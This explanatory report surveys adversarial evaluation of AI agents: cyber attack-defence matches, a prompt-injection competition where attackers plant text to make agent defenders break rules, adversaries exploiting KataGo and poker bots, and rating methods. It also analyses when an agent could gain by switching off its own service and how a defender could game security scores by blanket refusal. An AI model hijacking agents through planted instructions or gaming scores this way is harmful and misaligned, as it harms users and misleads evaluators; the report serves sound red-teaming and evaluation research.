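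Each agent has a private development environment, where it can study the code and test patches, and a production environment that runs the live service. The network between the two agents connects only their production services, so an agent can attack its rival's service but can't reach the machine on which the rival works.

The benchmark has 40 challenges. The designers adapted 14 from well-known human competitions, such as the DEF CON finals, and built the other 26 around publicly documented security holes in open-source software. They deployed a vulnerable and a repaired version of each challenge. A sample attack had to work on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one, and both had to pass the same functionality tests. Every challenge therefore has at least one patch that closes the hole without breaking the service. Review agents checked the challenges for rule problems, shortcuts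 and exploitability, and the researchers did a final review.

### Why the service has to stay up

The score has three equal parts: the rounds in which the agent captured the opponent's flag, the rounds in which it protected its own, and how well its service kept working. Without the third part, an agent could avoid ever losing a flag by switching its service off. If both agents did this, there would be nothing to attack and every match would end in a draw.

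A program in a separate container checks each service throughout the match. It first confirms that the process is running and answers over the network. Because a service could pass this check and still reject every real request, each challenge also has its own test of what the service is supposed to do. An agent that blocks all traffic, or deletes the vulnerable feature together with its useful functions, loses availability points.

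Earlier results suggest that the availability check makes a large difference. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 matches in which Claude Sonnet 4 played both sides, for 46 deployments. The agents patched a vulnerability in 25 deployments (54.3%), but kept the service fully available in only 11 of those (23.9% of all deployments). In one drawn match, a team gained 100 points for a flag and lost 100 for availability.

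*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also tracks whether each service is working, down or in a "mumble" state during its 20-minute matches. In competitions of this kind, "mumble" means that a service responds but doesn't work properly. CAIBench places its flags only once, at the start of the match. CyberArena places new flags in each round, which makes late repairs more valuable because an agent that loses the first flag can still protect the second and third.

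CyberArena's equal weights remove most of the reason to switch a service off, but not all of it. Take a round with one flag on each side, and suppose an agent can't find a patch and its opponent has a probability q of getting in. If the agent leaves its service on, it can expect 1 − q credits for protecting the flag and 1 for availability. If it switches the service off for the whole round, it gets 1 for the flag and 0 for availability. Its own score changes by

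1 − (2 − q) = q − 1,

which is never positive. At best, when the attack is certain to succeed, the agent breaks even.

Switching off can still improve the agent's lead over its opponent, which expected q credits for capturing the flag and now gets none. The lead changes by

(q − 1) + q = 2q − 1,

which is positive when q is above one half. So an agent that only wants to finish ahead in the match, and has run out of ideas for a patch, may have a reason to sabotage its own service. Doubling the weight of availability would remove this incentive. A short outage is harder to deter: if availability is the share of checks that the service passes, five minutes offline costs only a quarter of the round's availability credit, and might save the whole credit for the flag.

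### From undefended targets to live opponents

The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and the software around it in 466 valid matches. They also ran a single-player version with no defender, in which an agent had two attempts at each challenge. In this version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 of the 40 challenges. Against live opponents, their third-round capture rates on those 30 challenges were 52%, 37% and 35%, respectively.

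A benchmark of those 30 challenges would have given all three models a perfect score, but GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead of the other two in live matches. This is strong evidence that success against an undefended target is a poor predictor of success against a defended one.

The fall from 100% may reflect more than the opponents' patches. The researchers chose the 30 challenges because all three models had solved them, so the starting figure had to be 100%, and a second run without a defender might have scored a little lower. In a live match, an agent also has to divide its time between attacking and defending. A match with the same three rounds and duties, but against an opponent that never changes its service, would separate the effect of this extra work from the effect of patches.

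The gaps between the models may also be partly due to their opponents. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest agent overall, and the other two sometimes had to attack services it was defending, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The researchers estimated its score at 78.6 using a statistical model of all the matches, compared with 73.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 68.5 for GLM-5.3. The other nine agents scored between 56.3 and 67.1.

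For comparison with these scores, an agent with an average record of captures and losses would score about 67 if its service never failed. Either the agent that captures a flag or the one that protects it gets credit, so two agents whose services never fail average 66.7 points, whoever wins.

Spending more didn't guarantee a better result. A match cost $30.60 on average for Opus 5, $17.70 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $4.70 for GLM-5.3.

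### How long a patch holds

Agents that were good at attacking were usually good at defending too, with a correlation of 0.85. This may be partly because the copies start out identical, so an agent can use the same discovery for both attack and defense. The link was weaker for particular kinds of vulnerability. Except in cryptography, agents that were unusually good at exploiting one kind weren't reliably good at fixing it.

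The agents worked at very different speeds. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol deployed its first patch after a median of 2.3 minutes, while the medians for the other agents ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match against Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol captured the flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service half a minute later. It then tested the patch with its own attack and fixed a similar weakness nearby. Opus 4.8 had found the same hole and two variants of it, but deployed all three fixes in a single patch after 18.9 minutes. It never captured a flag in that match and lost its own in every round.

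Opus 4.8 diagnosed the problem more thoroughly, so its mistake was mainly the order in which it did things. A quick partial patch followed by a complete one would probably have been better, provided the first didn't break the service.

After GPT-5.6 Sol lost a flag, it lost the next round's flag 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others. Its faster repairs plausibly explain the difference. But as with the capture rates, the comparison is uneven, because the others had to defend against GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks and it did not.

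A patch may also fail against an attacker that changes its approach. *机器之心* is not the only evidence of this.

The article describes one CyberArena match in which the attacker got around a patch. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports the same problem in a different experiment, which used vulnerabilities that were not public. The attacker in that experiment won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the source code. In one of those rounds, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the patch and found a way past it.

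The 117 rounds aren't independent trials, because the same attacker and defender kept working from one round to the next. A single weak defence could produce a long run of losses. The attacker could also read the patch, whereas in CyberArena the two sides interact only through their live services. Seeing the exact changes makes the attacker's search much easier, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Both suggest that a defender should test a patch against new variations of an attack, because blocking the original is only weak evidence that the patch works.

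### The same model in different software

The software around the model, often called a *harness*, made a large difference for Opus 4.8 in *SWE-Duel*. An open competition in March and April 2026 tested this effect on a larger scale by giving every entrant the same model, the small open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The competition, described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), received 21 attacking harnesses and 20 defending ones, and the organisers added a baseline to each side.

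The target, or defender, is a language-model agent rather than a conventional program. It has a task, such as sorting support tickets or assessing vendors, and a rule it must not break, such as keeping a code secret. The attacker controls some of the text the defender reads and uses it to try to make the defender break the rule. After each failure, the attacker sees the defender's response and can try something else, for up to ten rounds. A program checks the defender's output for the forbidden result.

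The final battles used 21 scenarios that entrants had not seen during development. Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 scored battles, or 19.6%. With the model fixed, success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending harnesses, and by 23.3 points between the best and worst attacking harnesses.

In a separate experiment with a common harness, Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. Attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 16.8% of the time depending on the defending model, a difference of about nine points, compared with 26.5 points in the competition. This doesn't prove that harnesses matter more than models, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of entries, and the competition had about seven times as many defenders. But 26.5 points is a large enough difference that a model's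 security score means little unless the harness is also reported.

A defending harness could get a perfect security score by refusing every request, just as a CyberArena agent could protect its flag by switching the service off. The organisers therefore also gave the defenders ordinary requests, and the median team answered 96.6% of them helpfully on the first attempt. This shows that most teams didn't rely on blanket refusal, but the check didn't penalise refusal in the security battles, because the organisers ran it separately on the development tasks. The success rates also leave out 838 battles in which the defender's software failed. In CyberArena, the defender would have lost points for such a failure.

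### How much the attacker can learn

Attackers succeed much more often when they have more attempts. In the experiment with the three stronger models, they succeeded in at most 1% of battles in the first round, but in 7.9% to 16.8% over 15 rounds. The rate was still rising at the end, so a longer contest would have found more failures.

Repetition alone could produce much of this increase. An attack with a 1% chance of success has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries, which is close to the 16.8% for Gemini. A control experiment gives better evidence that the attackers learned. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles. Without that history, it won none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

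The defender normally starts afresh in every round, which helps the attacker. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds in another set of battles, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. Testing a defender without memory is realistic for many services, because a real attacker can often open a new session after each failure. But a defender that can recognise a returning attacker is harder to break than the main results suggest.

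Together, the three attacking models also found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though this took three times as many battles. A defender that survives one attacker may therefore have weaknesses that another would find.

Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials against the original defender, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. Because most of these attacks were specific to the original defender, a benchmark built from a fixed collection of old attacks would tend to favour any model that the original attackers had not targeted. Attacks could also transfer better in one direction than the other. Inputs that had broken GPT-5.4 also broke Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had broken Gemini broke GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

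## Searching for the opponent that beats a strong program

To look for a program's worst case, evaluators freeze the finished program so that it no longer changes, then train or search for an opponent solely to beat it. They do this because neither old attacks nor a high win rate against the available opponents shows how the program would do against an attack designed for it.

### What a successful search proves

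Small games don't require a search because the best response can be computed exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming. Go and no-limit poker are far too large for this method.

Freezing the program makes the search easier because the program then behaves like a fixed environment, which standard reinforcement learning can handle. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this method to track the progress of Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, by training new opponents against saved copies of it. In a three-player version of the game, these opponents won about 1.0 per round against an early copy and about 0.25 against later ones, so Solly had become harder to exploit, at least for this kind of learner.

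Suppose the search finds an opponent y′ for a program x in a symmetric zero-sum game. Then

expl(x) ≥ u(y′, x),

because the worst possible opponent wins at least as much as the one that the evaluators found. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound holds however badly y′ plays against everyone else, provided that it follows the rules. Evaluators estimate u(y′, x) from a limited number of games, so they should quote the lower end of the confidence interval. If they choose the best of many candidates, they should also test it again on fresh games, since the candidate with the best record has probably been lucky too.

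A search that finds no winning opponent doesn't set an upper bound on how well an opponent could do, since the search may have been too weak or looked in the wrong place. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reduces this risk by training three opponents with different methods and starting points and reporting the highest result. This result is still a lower bound, but a single failed training run can no longer make the program look safe.

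### Poker programs that lose more than folding would

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a search that needs no training. It plays ordinary hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against the program under test, and can look up how likely that program is to take each action with each hand it could hold.

1. At the start, it gives equal probability to every two-card hand that the program could hold.
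2. After each action by the program, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. It estimates the value of each of its own options by assuming that, unless the program folds at once, nobody will bet again.
4. It takes the option with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

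For a bet of a chips, the estimate in step 3 is

U(a) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a)],

where P is the pot, c is the cost of calling, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the chance of winning against the hands that it doesn't fold. Take a pot of 10 with nothing to call, and suppose that a bet of 10 makes the program fold half the time. If the searcher wins 30% of the time against the hands that stay in and 50% against those that fold, checking is worth 4 chips (40% of the pot) and betting is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5. So it bluffs.

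Lisý and Bowling tried this on four programs from an annual poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016, Slumbot and Act1. They also tested a large program that distinguishes every combination of cards but whose strategy covers only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. The table gives the search's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with one earlier entry, Hyperborean, for comparison. Folding every hand loses 750.

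| Options open to the search | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, in the last two betting rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Even allowing for sampling error, each of the four competition programs can lose more than 3,180 units per hand, over four times what it would lose by always folding. In the competition, the margin in every match among the top three had been under 24 units. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four in this test, although Slumbot had beaten it in direct play.

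The last column shows how a failed search can mislead. Using only the bet sizes that the full-card program was prepared for, the search lost 536 per hand, and an evaluator who stopped there might have thought the program safe. With other bet sizes it won 2,403, because the program has to treat an unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes it was prepared for.

Giving a search more options can make it weaker. When Lisý and Bowling allowed all 56 bet sizes from the first round, the winnings against Slumbot fell to 763, because the search is greedy and bets before it has much information. The method is also known to miss large winnings against a player that always calls. With the competition's stacks of 200 big blinds, waiting for all the cards and then going all-in with the better hand wins about 50 big blinds per hand, but a search that may only fold or call wins nothing.

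Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, applied a similar search to a program for competitive Pokémon battles, in which both players choose their moves at the same time. Yu compared two ways of choosing a move from the same network. One approximates an equilibrium on every turn, and the other, decoupled UCT, is a tree search that doesn't aim for one. The two were about even in direct play, where decoupled UCT won 51.7% of 2,048 games. Yu then built an opponent that is given the program's move probabilities and the true hidden information. It won 83.6% of games against decoupled UCT but only 49.6% against the equilibrium version.

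The equilibrium version relies on randomness to stay unpredictable. When it always played its most likely move, the same opponent won 77.7% of the time. Yu uses this deterministic setting in tests against fixed opponents, which can't exploit it, so those tests can't reveal the weakness.

The 49.6% is weaker evidence than the 83.6% because Yu's opponent chooses from the moves the program considered and relies on the program's estimates of who is ahead. If those estimates are wrong, or if the program didn't consider a strong reply, the opponent misses the opportunity too.

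### Beating KataGo while playing Go badly

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents, called adversaries, against frozen copies of it. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Each adversary planned ahead by using that network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

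An untrained adversary would have lost every game and learned slowly, so the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. They then increased the number of *visits*, the positions KataGo examines before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo running without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points under the computer rules in use. After the researchers added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too soon, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games. They searched again for an adversary, this time against the patched program, and found a much more serious weakness.

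In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. A human can see that the ring is in danger. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group.

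The closed ring seems to confuse the network. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, so that the ring is complete in one and open in the other. KataGo's internal activity was similar for both up to a late layer, where a few channels diverged. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Rings are also rare when the program plays itself, so it has few chances to correct the mistake.

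At 4,096 visits per move, where it is already much stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and both programs play each colour equally often, the value of the match is 0. KataGo's exploitability at this setting is then at least about 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. More search helped only a little. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

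Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The results are non-transitive, because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary. Its success against KataGo therefore doesn't come from playing better Go.

### Three defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The old adversary's results got steadily worse, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as its original training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

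In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, and also tested two other defences. For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
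| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two networks in the table had over twice as much training on ring positions as the one from May 2023. This defence had some effect. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the adversary that won 65% of its games against the December network won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The developers added positions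 from both attacks to the training in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues still found an attack with a larger ring that won more than half of its games against the May 2024 network.

The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But all the adversaries used variations of the ring attack, and learning to resist one variation helped little against the next, even though people find them equally easy to handle.

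The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might have handled large rings better. Tseng and colleagues trained one to professional strength, but a ring attack beat it in 78% of games. This rules out convolution as the sole cause, though a much larger transformer might do better.

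Blocking a known attack took little computation in all this work. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The researchers suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but the separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

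Later work has improved the networks without settling whether they are robust. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers, which lowered the estimated success of the original ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result shows that the network recognises the old attack better. The networks in the earlier defences also recognised that attack. The KataGo project released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but this description concerns ordinary play. Only an adversary trained against these networks could show whether the weakness remains.

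Other kinds of program show the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Training the network further on these attacks cut their success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak point. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, current methods for training against a live opponent still don't reliably produce strategies that an opponent trained to exploit them can't beat.

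### One reply or many

A search can also be as simple as trying several replies and keeping the best. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) measures how the number of replies changes a plan's score. The benchmark has 150 invented scenarios, such as a humanitarian evacuation or the interception of ships. The planner's plan stays fixed, while a responder draws k random counter-plans and picks one.

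Each plan has a quality q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r, where e is its effectiveness, c its cost and r its risk. The planner's advantage is

(q_plan − q_reply + 2) / 4,

so 0.5 means that the two plans are equally good.

| Replies sampled (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's advantage | 0.518 | 0.503 | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.480 |
| Quality of the chosen reply | 0.163 | 0.221 | 0.265 | 0.288 | 0.313 |

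With eight replies instead of one, the planner's win rate in a simplified simulation also fell, from 90% to 82%. The planner was the same, so a score of 0.518 or 0.486 means little without the value of k. The advantage was still falling at 16 replies, so even the last column isn't a worst case.

Advantage falls in the table mainly because the responder keeps the highest-quality reply, and a larger sample tends to contain a better one. Quality rises by 0.125 between one reply and eight, and a quarter of that increase accounts for almost the entire drop. The formula scores the two plans separately, so a given reply lowers the advantage of every plan it meets by the same amount. Sampling more replies therefore can't expose a flaw peculiar to one plan, of the kind the ring attack exposes in KataGo.

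A search for the opponent that most reduces one measure can miss the worst case on another. The eight-reply search reduced the planner's advantage more than any other responder did, but the planner's win rate against it was still 82%. Another responder, a scripted stand-in for a language model, left the planner with a higher advantage (0.496) but cut its win rate to 70%. Kapanova and colleagues stress that the scenarios are synthetic and that no live language model took part, so the benchmark isn't evidence about real planning.

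### Whether the adversary knows too much

Trained adversaries often have information that a real opponent would lack. Local best response uses the poker program's probabilities for hands it might hold, and Yu's opponent also sees the hidden part of the game. The KataGo adversaries could query the network without limit. A rival in a standard *CodeClash* tournament gets only match logs, from a program that changes every round. The lower bound on exploitability is still correct in such a contest, but it may greatly overstate a program's likely losses there.

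The usual reply is that many attackers do have repeated access. Anyone can download an open-source program and practise against it in private, and a customer can send a commercial service thousands of queries. Wang and colleagues chose their level of access to match these cases. But KataGo's history partly supports the objection. People had used the program heavily since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses until a deliberate search found them.

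Once somebody has found a weakness, others can use it with much less information. The KataGo adversary won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack from game records and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. This is the best answer to the objection, because one attacker with good access can publish a method that works for people who have no access.

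Attackers of language-model agents can also adjust to a defence after its release. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It rewrites its attacks against whichever defence is in place, so if a detector is trained on the earlier wordings, the benchmark produces new ones. The most robust defences in its tests restricted where the inputs to the agent's tools could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

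*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models while they learn to resist it. The attacker earns a reward for causing a real failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Defenders trained this way became steadily more robust on separate tests. The nine-round KataGo experiment suggests also testing the final defender by freezing it and training a new attacker against it, because KataGo beat every adversary from its own training but still lost to a new one.

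Assuming that the program is frozen favours the attacker. Tseng and colleagues point out that a defence could update while someone is learning to exploit it. A fair test of such a defence would pit the attacker against the updating system, not a frozen copy.

### Comparing two worst-case results

The table of KataGo attacks can't be used to rank the three defences. The transformer lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits and the May 2024 network lost 56%, but the transformer is a weaker player at the same number of visits, and the adversaries had different amounts of training. To compare two programs, evaluators have to know what resources the attacker used, what information it had and how many attempts it could make.

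The *budget* includes the computation used to train the attacker, the search the attacker is allowed during a game, and the search the defender uses. Against the program from the nine-round defence, the separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. Evaluators should report results at several budgets, because either figure alone would be misleading.

Attackers' *access* ranges from results alone to match logs, unlimited queries, source code and hidden information. If one program's attackers could query it freely and another's saw only logs, the second program may look safer just because its attackers knew less. The report should also state whether the program was frozen and whether it chose its moves at random, since changing only how moves were chosen moved Yu's result from 49.6% to 77.7%.

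The *number of attempts* includes how many attackers the evaluators trained. If each training run has a 20% chance of finding a serious weakness, one run will miss it 80% of the time, and ten independent runs will all miss it about 11% of the time. The separately trained KataGo adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, while the last adversary of the series won 42% of its games against the same program at 65,536 visits. An evaluator who had trained only the first would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the program was at high levels of search.

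Evaluators should also state how many tries an attacker gets at each target and whether one success is enough. A 4% success rate may be harmless in a tournament but disastrous for a service that an attacker can try repeatedly. *AutoDojo* reports estimates from single runs, on the grounds that one success shows what an attacker can do. Single runs are reasonable for proving that a defence can fail, but they are weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

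A fair comparison uses the same attack method, access, number of training runs and computation against both programs, and plots the attacker's success as its budget grows. Failed searches should also be reported, in enough detail for another team to compare the result with its own or try to beat it. For example, a paper could report that "five attackers with unlimited queries and 1,000 GPU-days each won at most 3% of games" instead of "we found no successful attack".

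## Turning match results into a score

A tournament produces a table showing how often each entrant beat each of the others. To rank the entrants, the designer has to reduce each row to a single number. Some methods reward large wins over weak opponents, and others mainly reward being hard to beat, so the same matches can produce different winners.

### One strength per player

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each player i a strength sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

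P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

*Elo ratings*, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, use the same curve on a different scale:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected win rate of 64%. The traditional method changes a player's rating after every game by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted score, and K is a step size such as 32.

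Under this method, the order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose two players start at 1200 and each win one game against the other. The first winner rises to 1216, then loses 17.5 points in the second game because they were the slight favourite. The player who won last finishes three points ahead, even though each player won once.

*CodeClash* avoids this by fitting all the results at once. If wᵢⱼ is the number of tournaments that model i won against model j, the fit finds the strengths that maximise

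log L = Σ [wᵢⱼ log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + wⱼᵢ log σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)] over all pairs i < j.

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed results most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction, so the researchers require the strengths to sum to zero. They then convert each strength to a rating, Rᵢ = 1200 + (400 / ln 10) × sᵢ. If only two models had played and one had won seven of ten tournaments, the gap in strength would be ln(7/3) = 0.85, or 147 rating points.

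The overall ratings have standard errors of 16 to 20 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 29-point lead over GPT-5 is uncertain. When the ratings were refitted to 1,000 resamples of the tournaments, about 98% of pairs of models kept their order, but the top place was only 90% consistent.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best-fitting ratings predict each player's actual total of wins. When every pair plays equally often, as in the main *CodeClash* study, ranking players by rating therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. Ratings add meaningful gaps between players and a prediction for each match, but the order still comes from an average over the field, so it depends on who entered.

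### Cycles

In a tournament between always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, each player wins one match and loses one. The fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match, although each pairing always has the same winner.

There is a simple test for whether a single strength per player can describe a set of results. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. In general, the logarithms of the odds must sum to zero around every loop of three players:

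log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a real violation among three Go programs: Zen, a version of AlphaGo that used a value network (which estimates who is ahead), and another that used a policy network (which suggests moves). Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

| Pairing | First program's actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
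|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

*Multidimensional Elo*, in its simplest form, gives each player two more numbers, a and b, and predicts

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ).

Each player's two numbers can be pictured as a point on a plane. If rock, paper and scissors sit at equal distances around a circle, the extra term is positive for each player against the one it beats and negative against the one it loses to, so the predictions can be right even though all three have the same r. The method still doesn't produce a winner, because no player in a perfect cycle deserves first place.

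### Duplicate entries

If someone enters a second copy of always-rock, paper beats two opponents and loses to one, for a total of +1. Scissors beats one and loses to two, for a total of −1, and both copies of rock score 0. Paper now leads the tournament, although none of the strategies has changed.

Elo has the same problem. If each match counts once and the rocks draw with each other, the best fit puts paper 92 points above rock and scissors 92 points below rock. These ratings give paper a 74% chance of beating scissors, although scissors always beats paper. A developer could therefore raise a program's rating by entering many copies of an opponent that it beats. Multidimensional Elo doesn't prevent this either, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023).

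Near-duplicates can also enter without any intent to manipulate the ranking. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaggle's Game Arena, which ranks 39 language models, including Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, across ten games. If successive versions play alike, a model that happens to do well against that style gets credit for it four times.

### Nash averaging

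*Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, weights each opponent so that duplicates do not affect the score. It finds the weights by solving a second game whose payoffs come from the table of results.

1. Convert each win rate into log-odds, Aᵢⱼ = log(pᵢⱼ / pⱼᵢ), so that an even match scores 0.
2. Imagine two people who each choose a mixture of entrants, with the payoff being the average log-odds of one mixture against the other.
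3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the one with maximum entropy).
4. Score each entrant by its average log-odds against that equilibrium mixture.

In the example with two rocks, the log-odds would be infinite because the results are certain, so the table uses +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Entrant | Plain total | Weight as an opponent | Nash average |
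|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Second rock | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Paper gains 1/6 from each rock and loses 1/3 to scissors, for a total of 0. The two rocks split the 1/3 weight that a single rock would have had, and a hundred copies would do the same. Any split would be an equilibrium, so the method needs the maximum-entropy rule to pick one.

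When the entrants have a clear order of strength, Nash averaging gives the best one all the weight. Every other score then depends only on results against that entrant, so beating weak entrants earns nothing. The method therefore favours entrants that are hard to beat, but it measures this only against opponents in the field. In the three-player round robin of random, always-rock and always-paper, always-paper and random each score 0 and always-rock scores −1/2, so always-paper ties for first even though it is easily exploited.

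A small change in one win rate can also change the scores abruptly. Suppose program A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C beats A 50.1% of the time. The three form a cycle, so they all score 0. If A instead beats C 50.1% of the time, A gets all the weight and B's score falls to about −1.5, even though B's own results have not changed. With a limited number of matches, chance could easily decide which of these scores B gets. Users of the method should recompute the scores on resampled results to see whether they hold.

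Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the idea to results on 54 Atari games, treating the games as opponents. Human players tied for first with the best agents of the time, because the equilibrium put its weight on games that those agents found hard. The researchers took this as a sign that the collection favoured games that agents were good at. They acknowledge that users may have good reasons to disagree with the weights, and that the method's results depend on the quality of its data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when results from many more are available.

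### Later ratings that resist duplicates

The guarantees of Nash averaging cover two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first duplicate-resistant rating for games with any number of players and any payoffs. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a joint plan for all the players and none of them can gain by committing to a different strategy beforehand. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) extends Nash averaging to the same class of games and uses a new entropy measure to choose among equilibria.

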